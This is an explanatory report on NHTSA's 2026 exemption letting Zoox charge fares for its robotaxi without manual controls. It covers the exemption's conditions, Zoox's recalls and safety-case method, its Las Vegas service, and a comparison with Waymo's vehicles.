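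NHTSA can test for this too. Standard No. 135 already provides for cars that send the pedal's signal by wire. The tester causes a fault in the electrical circuit and measures the stop, and the same procedure would work if the signal came from a computer. The pedal's replacement is therefore mainly redundant hardware, and depends little on the quality of the driving software.

A pedal would add little to the safety of a robotaxi because it helps only if someone who knows how to drive is sitting behind it. A taxi passenger may be in the back seat, asleep, or unable to drive.

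But none of the tests in No. 135 measures whether the ADS brakes at the right moment, because the test driver, or the engineer sending the command, decides when to brake. At 45 mph a vehicle covers about 10 meters in half a second, so software that recognized a pedestrian half a second late would lengthen a 39-meter stop by about a quarter. Braking too readily is also dangerous, as Zoox found when other road users ran into the back of its test cars.

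### The public comments

Businesses, free-market advocates and a disability group supported the application. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors limited government, argued that requirements for pedals, mirrors and wipers are based on an assumption about drivers and do not make a driverless vehicle safer. It wanted regulators to look at outcomes, and warned that slow decisions would drive investment in autonomous vehicles abroad. Petricone and Negatu (2026) wrote for the Consumer Technology Association that these vehicles would help older people, people with disabilities and others who cannot drive to get around. The American Council of the Blind (2026) also supported Zoox. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) emphasized American leadership in the technology in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*.

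The supporters' points are reasons to want a robotaxi that drives well, and a blind passenger may have more to gain from one than anybody else. Those points were relevant to NHTSA's decision, because under the statute it considers the public interest as well as safety, but they are not evidence that Zoox's robotaxi drives well.

MEMA (2026), the trade association of vehicle suppliers, gave more qualified support, backing exemptions as long as the evidence showed equal or greater safety. It asked NHTSA to explain clearly how it judges equivalence in an unconventional design, to use transparent and objective criteria, and to check for redundancy and fail-safe behavior. MEMA's members make brakes, lamps and automated driving systems, and they cannot easily design parts for a test that NHTSA has not clearly defined.

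MEMA also cited earlier proceedings on camera systems that replace side mirrors, in which regulators recognized that cameras could widen the view and shrink blind spots. The precedent only partly helps Zoox on No. 111, because those systems show the image to a person, who decides what to do. Zoox's vehicle relies on software to interpret the image, so a wider view is useful only if the software interprets it correctly.

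The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject the application. It endorsed separate comments from the Transport Workers Union, the transportation division of the SMART union and the Service Employees International Union. Its legal argument relied on NHTSA's guidance, under which an exemption is not a way to excuse noncompliance just because a rule is inconvenient or does not suit the manufacturer's preferred design. Under the same guidance, a petition to change the rules may be the best course for a vehicle very different from anything on the road. The federation also feared that granting the request would make Zoox's terms the de facto standard for the industry.

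The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because the guidance says only that a rule change "may be" the best path, and Congress created the overall safety ground for vehicles that are as safe as others but cannot meet the standards. NHTSA has also started to do what the federation asked. In June 2026 it proposed to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and it plans to change most of the provisions it waived for Zoox. The worry about precedent is stronger, because the exemption came first and later applicants will use it to gauge what the agency will accept.

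The unions also argued that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure in a vehicle without ordinary controls, that Zoox had described its operating limits too vaguely, and that it had not dealt with the possibility that someone could interfere with the vehicle remotely. Zoox had given some attention to the risk of trapped passengers, since it had put a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide in the public file in January. A trapped passenger's escape depends on whether the doors work without power and whether rescuers know how to open them, rather than on whether the vehicle has a steering wheel.

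Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle safety rules, criticized the evidence, telling the Associated Press that there "really was no data behind the promises" (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*). But the R Street Institute had urged NHTSA to approve the application because of the data Zoox had provided.

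The two groups could disagree so completely partly because Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its evidence confidential. The public docket contains redacted versions of the application, its nine original appendices and the answers to the agency's questions. NHTSA could read the redacted material, which Kurdock could not, so its decision may deserve more trust than the public file alone would justify. But outsiders have no way to check that decision, and the process was less open than MEMA, a supporter, had requested.

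### The conditions

The operating rules are in the Operational Authorization, which NHTSA can change without a new application from Zoox. When NHTSA asked for comments, it said it might change such terms through letters it would make public, but it did not promise to ask for comments on the changes first.

Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States. Zoox calls its remote staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". According to NHTSA, passengers could speak to the remote center at any time during the demonstration program. The assistants matter most when the ADS has stopped and cannot decide how to continue, or when a passenger is ill or frightened. They are unlikely to prevent a sudden crash, since someone watching remotely would rarely have time to understand the danger and react.

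According to Baker Donelson, the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather, and a child under eight may not ride without someone older. The age limit addresses the supervision of small children, which none of the eight standards covers. A human taxi driver can see that a child has unbuckled a belt or wants to get out in traffic, but Zoox's vehicle may have no adult on board.

Zoox must tell NHTSA about important software and hardware releases. After an incident, it must report within set periods and supply crash data, video and police reports. It must also report monthly on events such as disengagements of the ADS, lane departures and tickets for moving violations. The reports NHTSA required during the demonstration concentrated on times when the system disengaged, lost its connection or braked hard. Tickets and lane departures are useful additions because an ADS can run a red light without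 any of those events.

Zoox must also publish maps of where its vehicles operate. This is probably the most useful condition for people who live in those areas and for the local fire department, because it does not depend on what NHTSA chooses to release.

If NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order Zoox to stop operating every vehicle, and Zoox must have the means to do so. Baker Donelson calls this a "kill switch". This power makes more sense for a robotaxi fleet than for ordinary cars because a fault in shared software may be present in every vehicle at once, while human drivers make mistakes separately. Stopping the whole fleet can also be dangerous, particularly if vehicles halt in traffic or in front of an ambulance. The danger depends largely on whether Zoox can bring them to a safe place first.

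NHTSA may also modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. Morrison told Reuters that the agency could withdraw the exemption itself if it saw "major safety issues".

Although NHTSA rejected the unions' main request, the conditions cover much of what they had asked for if it approved the exemption.

| What the unions requested | What NHTSA required |
|---|---|
| Zoox keeps control of its vehicles at all times | Remote assistants always available, and no sale of vehicles to the public |
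| Reporting on the safety workforce | All remote operators in the United States |
| NHTSA approves changes to operating conditions in advance | NHTSA sets and changes them through Operational Authorizations |
| Data on malfunctions, remote interventions and other departures from expected performance | Incident reports, and monthly reports on events such as disengagements and lane departures |

The conditions match the unions' requests least closely on the workforce, because knowing that the remote operators are in the United States does not show how many vehicles each one handles or how long a shift lasts. The unions also wanted NHTSA to stop Zoox from marketing the vehicles to public transit agencies, which would have protected their members' jobs as well as passengers. Baker Donelson's summary of the conditions does not mention such a ban.

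### Did NHTSA judge how well the vehicle drives?

The most serious criticism of the exemption is that NHTSA compared the vehicle's equipment with the standards but left its driving largely untested. Much of this follows from the statute, which requires the agency to compare the applicant's vehicle with one that meets every standard. That vehicle has a human driver, whose ability no federal standard measures, and states decide who is fit to hold a license. It is therefore natural to read the test as a comparison of equipment, such as brakes with brakes and sensors with mirrors.

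The two subjects are harder to separate when the missing equipment helped the driver see. A camera is as good as a mirror only if the software detects a cyclist in the image and responds, so a finding that Zoox's sensors can replace mirrors assumes that the ADS can do this. In the same month as the grant, Zoox recalled its whole fleet to update software that might not detect heavy smoke, a fault that none of the eight standards would have revealed.

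NHTSA has said that it has no authority to demand more. This is right for a vehicle that its manufacturer certifies, since the agency can enforce only existing standards. It also cannot simply require an ADS to drive safely, because the Safety Act requires standards to be objective, meaning that a test must give a definite result that does not depend on the examiner's opinion. Such a test is much easier to write for a 70-meter stop than for good judgment at a busy intersection. NHTSA says that the performance standards it is developing will be the world's first to meet that requirement.

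The claim is less convincing for an exemption. Zoox had no right to one, and NHTSA also had to find that granting it was in the public interest. The law lets the agency attach any terms it "considers appropriate". NHTSA said in the Federal Register that these include terms to ensure the exemption serves the public interest and to let the agency oversee how the vehicles operate. It had already asked Zoox about the ADS. It could probably also have required Zoox to publish a full safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use, before carrying a paying passenger. The lack of a standard limited what NHTSA could include in the equivalence finding, but it did not prevent the agency from requiring evidence about the driving as a condition of the grant.

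The BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee drafted in May 2026, is an example of what a fuller safety requirement might look like. It would require manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles to produce a safety case. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, they would have to explain their validation testing, their cybersecurity plan, and how the system detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The safety case would compare the automated vehicle with a similar one driven by a human, which is the comparison Zoox's critics wanted. However, the draft covers a different class of vehicle, and the firm reports that efforts in Congress have stalled for now.

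NHTSA had some evidence of how Zoox's vehicles drove, from almost a year of monthly reports under the demonstration exemption, and it probably considered that record. But a small fleet drives too few miles in a year to show much about rare, severe crashes. Human drivers in the United States have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and Zoox had 3 million miles of data by August 2026. Even a perfect record over that distance could not show that the vehicle was as good as a human driver at avoiding deaths.

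The public has less information. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, complains that most companies do not report how far their autonomous vehicles drive, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate. It also says that there is no clear rule on which incidents companies must report. Companies therefore report many minor bumps that a human driver would never mention, so a simple count of crashes can make a robotaxi look worse than it is. Without federal performance standards, developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are ready. Axios noted this when Zoox released an account of its own decision on 12 August, after it had begun charging passengers.

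The oversight conditions address part of the criticism. NHTSA will see crashes, citations and software changes, and it can quickly restrict the service if they reveal a problem. The agency has said it wants to use the data to help write a national standard for vehicles with an ADS. But NHTSA will be collecting this evidence while passengers are already riding, and it has discretion over whether to step in. A published limit, such as a crash rate above which Zoox had to stop expanding, would have made it clearer to both the company and the public what counts as failure.

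Refusing the exemption would not have closed the gap either, because robotaxis with steering wheels also face no federal driving test. A refusal would have kept a vehicle without mirrors and wipers from charging fares, but Kurdock's concern would still have applied to every robotaxi on the road. His criticism is of the federal rules, and the exemption gave NHTSA more information about Zoox, and more control over it, than the agency has with a company that complies with those rules.

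Morrison expects NHTSA to develop the first federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Zoox's exemption expires before then, on 31 July 2028. Zoox will have to apply again before there is any federal test of how well its vehicle drives, unless NHTSA finishes the new standards early or changes the eight older ones enough to make an exemption unnecessary.

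## Zoox's paid service in Las Vegas

The Zoox robotaxi is a box-shaped electric vehicle whose two ends look the same. It seats four passengers in two rows that face each other. It drives equally well in either direction, so it can leave a hotel driveway without turning around. Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews to recognize it by its symmetry and by the sensor pods at its four corners. It has doors on both sides, but only those on the safer side of the street open, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).

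The pods hold cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zoox (2025) told California's utilities commission in a letter that together these sensors have a range of 200 meters in every direction. At 45 mph, the vehicle takes about ten seconds to cover that distance. Its top speed is 75 mph (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*), but the federal limit on its routes gives it little chance to reach that speed in service.

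Nobody on board can take over after a breakdown, so Zoox duplicated the main parts. The vehicle has two batteries and two motors and can run on one of each, according to Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021). A brochure from Zoox (2025) describes the bidirectional steering as its own backup, presumably because the wheels at one end can steer if those at the other end fail. Zoox also designed new air bags, including a horseshoe-shaped curtain, to protect riders facing backward as well as forward. The vehicle will not move if its sensors detect that a passenger is not wearing a seat belt properly.

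In June 2026 Zoox showed a version of its robotaxi meant for production. Carscoops' *Zoox Unveils Its Production-Intent Robotaxi, Arrives Later This Year* (2026) said it should be on the road before the end of the year. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* (2026) listed softer seats, a lighter interior, a sharper passenger screen and larger cupholders. Zoox also improved the two-way audio near the doors and added rotating reflectors, probably so the red ones can always face the rear.

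### A fleet of about 100

Zoox had built few robotaxis beyond the 105 it was running at the time of the grant. Its factory in Hayward, California, can scale up to making 100 vehicles a week, according to a Business Insider report cited by eWeek. At that rate, Zoox would reach its federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year in 25 weeks. To reach the 10,000 a year it hopes for, it would have to build more than 190 a week.

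The company is preparing for that volume. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that it recently leased two more buildings in Hayward totaling over 350,000 square feet, compared with 220,000 at its existing factory. Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to scale the technology. He said Amazon, which bought the company for $1.2 billion in 2020, understood that the project would take more time and capital than Zoox had projected.

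### From the grant to the first fare

Funk and O'Neil reported that Zoox still needed state and local approval to charge for rides after it received the federal grant. It had already been working with regulators in Nevada and California on the conditions for commercial service (Vimal, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis*). On 5 August, six days after NHTSA announced the grant, Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August. The short gap suggests that it had met most of Nevada's requirements in advance.

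Approval is slower in California because two agencies must grant it. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Both agencies distinguish trials from commercial deployment, and Zoox's permit from the commission covered only a pilot program.

Even the pilot was subject to rules written for cars with drivers. The commission requires passenger carriers to put each vehicle through a 19-point inspection before it enters service, and again every 12 months or 50,000 miles. The inspection covers the wipers, the mirrors, the speedometer, the muffler and the mechanism that adjusts the front seat, none of which the robotaxi has. The commission excused Zoox from those items in December 2024, but Zoox had to ask again in August 2025 because its first request had relied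 on the claim that the vehicle met the federal standards.

In December 2025, Zoox expected to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, according to *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025). Paid rides in Las Vegas began several months late, and San Francisco riders were still not paying in early December 2026.

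### Fares, routes and riders

Zoox began charging fares on schedule, and Axios reported that week that passengers in Las Vegas were paying. Zoox charges a starting fare plus amounts for distance and time, and shows the total before the rider books. It aims to match the prices of the "comfort" tier of ride-hailing apps, which costs more than their basic service, according to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. Taxes are extra, and Zoox may add a fee for trips to or from the airport, the Sphere or T-Mobile Arena. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) reported that the company declined to give its rates, so only someone who opens the app can compare its prices with Uber's.

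Zoox sets the fare before the ride, based on the best route available, and does not raise it if the robotaxi takes a longer one. But its vehicles cannot use Interstate 15, which runs beside the Strip, because of the federal speed limit on their routes. A passenger may therefore pay for a slower trip than a human driver would make.

The free service opened on 10 September 2025 with rides between a handful of places, including Resorts World, Topgolf, New York-New York, Luxor and Area15, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025). Zoox expanded the area in March 2026. On 3 September it began offering rides between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, the first airport it has served, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). The airport probably matters more to the business than any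 single hotel, because visitors arrive without a car and expect to pay for the ride into town.

Popularity is harder to measure. In March 2026 Zoox reported totals of about 350,000 passengers and nearly 2 million driverless miles. By early August it reported nearly 1 million riders and more than 3 million miles across Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Between the two announcements the fleet drove a little over 1.5 miles per rider, which is consistent with short trips by groups sharing a vehicle.

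Almost all of those riders traveled free. Zoox's total was still roughly 1 million in December, according to Maxwell, so the public figures do not show how many people have ridden since the fares began, or whether the fares deterred some riders. By comparison, Waymo sells about 500,000 trips a week.

### Six cities, one with fares

Las Vegas was still the only city where Zoox charged in early December 2026.

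| City | Stage in early December 2026 | Next step Zoox has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Open to the public, with fares since 10 August | None |
| San Francisco | Free rides for early riders from a waitlist | Paid service, with no date |
| Austin | Limited rollout, free as of August | Paid service, with no date |
| Miami | Limited rollout, free as of August | Paid service, with no date |
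| Atlanta | Employees, families and friends only | Early riders in 2027 |
| Santa Monica | Employees, families and friends only | Waitlist for the Los Angeles area in 2027 |

San Francisco is the most advanced of the markets where Zoox does not yet charge for rides. Zoox recently added eight neighborhoods there, including the Sunset, the Richmond, the Haight and Bayview, and its service now covers much of the city. The vehicles run from 7 am to 2 am every day. Only members of Zoox Explorers can book them, through a program that gives free rides in return for feedback. Zoox has not said when it will open the service to everyone else, but people on the waitlist can take a free loop ride from a lounge in Union Square.

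Zoox launched in its two newest markets, Atlanta and Santa Monica, in November. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* dates the Atlanta launch to the middle of the month, and Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, reported the Santa Monica launch on 25 November. Zoox had driven test cars in both areas since spring 2025, about a year and a half before it introduced robotaxis there. Spreading a small fleet over several cities exposes its software to more kinds of streets but leaves fewer vehicles to earn fares in Las Vegas.

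Riders may eventually find the robotaxis without Zoox's own app. In March 2026 the company agreed with Uber to offer them on Uber's platform.

### Crashes and recalls

Zoox filed five recalls with NHTSA between March 2025 and July 2026. All five concerned the driving software, and the company fixed each fault with an update.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What happened | Fault in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
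| March 2025 | 258 | Motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars | Braked hard without need |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Robotaxi and car collided in Las Vegas on 8 April; no injuries | Above 40 mph, misjudged a car edging out of a driveway |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | E-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco on 8 May; minor injuries | Could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle |
| 22 December 2025 | 332 | 62 needless lane crossings; no collisions | Several errors near intersections |
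| 16 July 2026 | 105 | Robotaxi entered a smoky fire scene on 20 June; no injuries | Could fail to detect heavy smoke |

The first four recall filings covered Zoox's converted test cars as well as its robotaxis, so the smaller number of vehicles recalled in 2026 does not mean that the fleet shrank. *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls*, a web page based on NHTSA's data, gives a total of 1,235 vehicles, but that is the sum of the five filings and counts many vehicles several times.

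The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) covered the first recall, which followed an investigation that NHTSA opened in 2024.

In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi and a car collided after the car crept out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and stopped. The robotaxi's software had planned its path on an overconfident prediction that the car would keep going. Zoox halted all its driverless vehicles, found that the error arose only above 40 mph, and two days later resumed driving in areas with lower speeds, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

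A month later the scooter rider fell right next to the robotaxi, which then began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that below half a meter per second the software could stop detecting someone lying close to the vehicle. This was potentially the most dangerous of the five faults, because a human driver who had just felt a bump would normally get out and look. Zoox again halted all driverless operations, this time for 13 days.

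Zoox handled the lane crossings differently. On 26 August 2025, a robotaxi turned too wide and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox kept its vehicles driving while it monitored them for similar events, and opened the Las Vegas service to the public two weeks later. It released a partial fix in November and a fuller one on 19 December, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) shows. Zoox had good reason to collect cases because the crossings had several causes, but it carried passengers for more than three months with a fault it knew about.

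Recalls and crash counts are both imperfect measures of how well a fleet drives. A company that owns every vehicle can correct all of them within days and loses little by filing a recall, so a long list of recalls may partly reflect candor. NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Dividing that figure by the 2 million driverless miles Zoox had announced that month would not give a valid crash rate, because the mileage excludes converted cars, which also drive in autonomous mode but with a person at the wheel. The count also does not separate crashes that Zoox caused from those in which someone else hit a Zoox vehicle.

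Richman (2026) reported in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers have injured test drivers at both Waymo and Zoox, even without a collision, and that some needed months off work.

### Smoke, fire crews and NHTSA's letter

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, where the fire crew had not yet placed cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. One of Zoox's remote staff then guided it out in reverse. Zoox told NHTSA five days later and reported that it had found no similar events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

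Accounts differ on where this happened. The recall report gives no location. Maxwell pointed to a garage fire in a San Francisco alley on the same day, while *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* (Moriarty, 2026) placed the event in Las Vegas. Las Vegas is more likely because the road in the recall report had three through-lanes.

On 8 July NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defense that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He said NHTSA would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

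The letter named no company. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the letter followed several prominent incidents with Waymo cars, and the penalties were unclear. Zoox's safety committee decided on its recall the day before the letter's date, so the letter did not prompt the decision. Zoox updated the software on 15 July, and NHTSA approved the commercial exemption two weeks later.

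The smoke case shows why Morrison's complaint is hard to resolve with a single fix. Software can learn to recognize cones and flashing lights, but smoke hides objects, so the safe response is to stay away before knowing what is behind it. Zoox therefore also strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, which can help only when the company knows about the fire in time.

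### How Zoox decides that its vehicle is safe

Two days after charging its first fares, Zoox published its method for clearing vehicles to drive. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reproduces the company's account. Before Zoox releases any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operations, it estimates how many miles the fleet would drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate includes harm to people outside the vehicle. If the figures fall short of its targets, Zoox does not release the change.

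Most of the evidence about the driving comes from simulation. One program searches for the conditions in which a simulated collision is most likely, and Zoox then weights the results by how often its real vehicles meet such conditions. In simplified form, the rate of collisions per mile is

R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where each f is how often per mile the robotaxi meets a certain situation, and each p is the chance that the situation ends in a collision. If a certain kind of left turn came up once in 10,000 miles and went wrong once in 1,000 attempts, it would add one collision per 10 million miles. Zoox also replays recorded drives through new software and stages awkward scenes on a closed course. Before clearing a release for driverless use, it runs the software in test cars with people at the wheel.

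Zoox also accounts for the risk of mechanical failure and of mistakes by its remote staff, who can suggest a route but never drive the vehicle. A second program with its own perception system checks each planned path and can intervene. The vehicle has no wipers, but Zoox says it treats the system that cleans the sensors like a conventional windshield wiper under this framework.

This is specific enough for an engineer to criticize, unlike a promise of safety. But The Next Web pointed out that Zoox gives neither its target nor its fleet's current figure. The company says only that it aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. Outsiders can't tell by how much the vehicle passed, and they can't test whether the simulated pedestrians and cars behave like real ones.

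The benchmark is also open to argument. Zoox derives it from national crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use. Those data include crashes involving drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Zoox does apply a stricter standard to a set of rare emergencies, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well in simulation as a competent human.

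The recalls are the best outside test of the clearance process. Zoox used such a process in April 2025 to approve the fix for the Las Vegas collision. The lane crossings continued in later releases, and the smoke fault was in software that Zoox put on the road in April 2026. The process may well have stopped worse faults that nobody outside the company heard about. But the sum can include only situations that engineers thought of or vehicles had encountered. A situation as rare as an unmarked fire scene adds almost nothing to the sum, even when the software handles it badly.

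Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president who leads the safety analysis, told Axios that the company had relied on analysis because a vehicle without controls could not build up supervised miles as Waymo's cars had. Zoox compares its predictions with what happens on the road, and 3 million miles is enough to check them for minor collisions, which are fairly common, but not for deaths. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n. For 3 million miles, that limit is one fatal crash per million miles, dozens of times the human rate. Zoox's prediction about deaths will therefore depend on simulation until the fleet is much larger.

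## Waymo's paid rides in cars that keep their controls

Waymo had been charging for rides for more than seven years when Zoox collected its first fare. It launched Waymo One as a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee behind the wheel in case the software failed. In October 2020 it opened paid rides there to the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo needed no exemption for either step because it fitted its ADS to cars that already met the federal standards, and no federal cap limited how many it could run. It was not trying to charge for rides in a car without manual controls.

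### Permission from California

States could still delay Waymo, and California did. In early 2022, the state let Waymo charge in San Francisco only with a safety driver behind the wheel (Hawkins, *Waymo to start charging money for its robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). Waymo asked in December 2022 to charge without one. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) agreed on 10 August 2023, exactly three years before the date Zoox set for its first paid rides. CPUC (2023) announced that Waymo and Cruise could both charge at any time of day.

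Waymo waited longer for approval of its newest vehicle, the Ojai. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cleared the Ojai in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. The commission's staff approved it 198 days later, on 14 August, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The staff had taken 42 and 54 days on Waymo's two previous requests to expand its service. This time they wanted more detail on how Waymo keeps children from riding alone and how it looks after passengers during a large disruption. San Diego's transit agency protested that the cars could block its buses and trolleys and harm the taxi trade, but the staff ruled that these objections fell outside their review.

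Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that Waymo could not charge Californians for rides in the Ojai while it waited for a regulator's approval. Like Zoox, Waymo was giving free rides in a new vehicle, even though the Ojai has a steering wheel. The early Ojai rides in Phoenix were also free. Waymo opened the vehicle to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix about a week after the approval. Zoox had set 10 August as its start date, so it probably charged for rides in a purpose-built robotaxi a few days before Waymo did.

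### Turning a Jaguar into a robotaxi

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-Paces, an electric SUV that Jaguar also sold to private buyers. Jaguar had to certify the model before selling it in the United States, so the car came with the mirrors, wipers, defogger and brake pedal that Zoox's vehicle lacks. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly disabling a part that a safety standard requires. Converting the car to drive itself therefore has to involve adding equipment and leaving those parts working.

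Waymo adds cameras, radar and lidar to the car's roof and body, and computers to interpret what they detect. The sixth and latest version of the system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Electrek and Forbes. That is 42% fewer sensors than the fifth version, which the Jaguars carry.

The computers then send electronic commands to the steering, motors and brakes. A shaft still links the Jaguar's steering wheel to the front wheels, so the steering wheel turns by itself as the car rounds a corner. The unused pedals also remain. Passengers can ride in front, but Waymo tells them to keep out of the driver's seat.

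Keeping the controls also made the software easier to develop. An employee could sit at the wheel of the same model that passengers would later use, and take over when the software made a mistake. Zoox had to do that testing in converted Toyotas.

### Why the Ojai has a steering wheel

Waymo has wanted to remove manual controls from its cars for years. In August 2019, Waymo, Cruise and other companies called on NHTSA to rewrite its rules for cars without them, Hawkins reported in *Self-driving carmakers urge regulators to whiff the steering wheel out the window*. Waymo wanted the agency to act "promptly", according to Digital Trends' *Waymo asks the government to stop requiring steering wheels for autonomous cars*.

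In December 2021 Waymo announced that Zeekr, an electric brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, would supply a vehicle designed for ride-hailing, and said riders would "one day experience an interior without steering wheel and pedals" (Waymo, 2021). Engineers in Gothenburg, Sweden, developed the vehicle, later named the Ojai, specifically as a robotaxi, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). The original prototype had no steering wheel, but the version at the CES trade show in January 2026 had one (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go*, 2026).

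EVwire, a trade news site, says Waymo added the wheel to meet current regulations. This is very likely right, but the explanation is EVwire's own. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026), the post that introduced the Ojai to riders, praises its doors, floor and screens but doesn't explain the wheel. TTNews reports that Waymo gave lower costs and a better ride for passengers as reasons for moving to a purpose-built vehicle.

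The number of cars Waymo imports is another good reason to keep the steering wheel. AutoGuide's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders* reported in August that Forbes had counted more than 2,600 Zeekr vehicles that Waymo brought into the country in 2026 alone. An exemption like Zoox's covers 2,500 vehicles a year, so Waymo would have exceeded it before the end of summer.

There is no public sign that Waymo has applied for an exemption or set a date for a vehicle without manual controls. It may be keeping the option open, since The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* describes the Ojai's steering wheel as "removable", though that is the outlet's word. An Ojai without its wheel and pedals would face the same standards that Zoox could not meet. But if NHTSA finishes changing those standards, Waymo could order the vehicle without controls and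 deploy it without an exemption or a cap. Transport Topics expects the changes could help Waymo as well as Zoox and Tesla.

### Cabin, turning and recovery

| | Waymo's Ojai | Zoox's robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Seating | Four-seat minivan with a driver's position | Four seats in two facing rows |
| Cabin | Flat floor, low step, wide sliding doors | No driver's position |
| Turning round | Has a front and a back, so it has to turn | Drives equally well either way |
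| Recovery on the street | A person can get in and drive it | Nobody on board can drive it; remote staff suggest a route |
| Manufacture | Zeekr builds the vehicle in China; Waymo and Magna finish it in Arizona | Zoox builds it in California |
| Number in service, summer 2026 | About 300 | 105 |

The Ojai offers much of the comfort of a purpose-built cabin without needing an exemption. It has a flat floor, three large screens, braille labels and a handle to help people in and out. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) calls it a four-seat minivan. Zoox's vehicle also seats four, so leaving out the controls has not let Zoox carry more people, unless Bloomberg's count includes the driver's seat. It has let Zoox seat passengers facing each other and give them the space around the dashboard.

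Zoox's vehicle can drive in either direction, which saves perhaps half a minute on some trips, since an Ojai needs room to turn around. A vehicle with a steering wheel could also drive both ways, but the wheel would be at the wrong end half the time, so the feature suits a cabin without controls.

Manual controls help when something breaks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that emergency crews occasionally get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way, though he did not know how often. This can be faster than waiting for a tow truck. Depot staff can also move a car whose computers have failed. But controls help little when a large part of the fleet stops at once, because a person has to reach every car. In its protest to the CPUC, San Diego's transit agency cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of how Waymo's cars could block streets.

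### Cost and supply

An adapted car is cheap to start with and expensive to repeat, while a purpose-built one is the reverse. In simple terms, the average cost of a vehicle is

C = F/n + v

where F is the cost of designing the vehicle and equipping a factory for it, n is the number built, and v is the cost of parts and labor for each one. If F were $500 million, it would add $5 million to each of the first 100 vehicles but only $50,000 to each of 10,000. Jaguar had spread its F over private buyers, so Waymo could start with a few cars at a tolerable price. It paid for this through v, since each car had a driver's cockpit that Waymo did not need and required a conversion afterwards. Zoox bears the whole of F itself and has so far spread it over a very small fleet.

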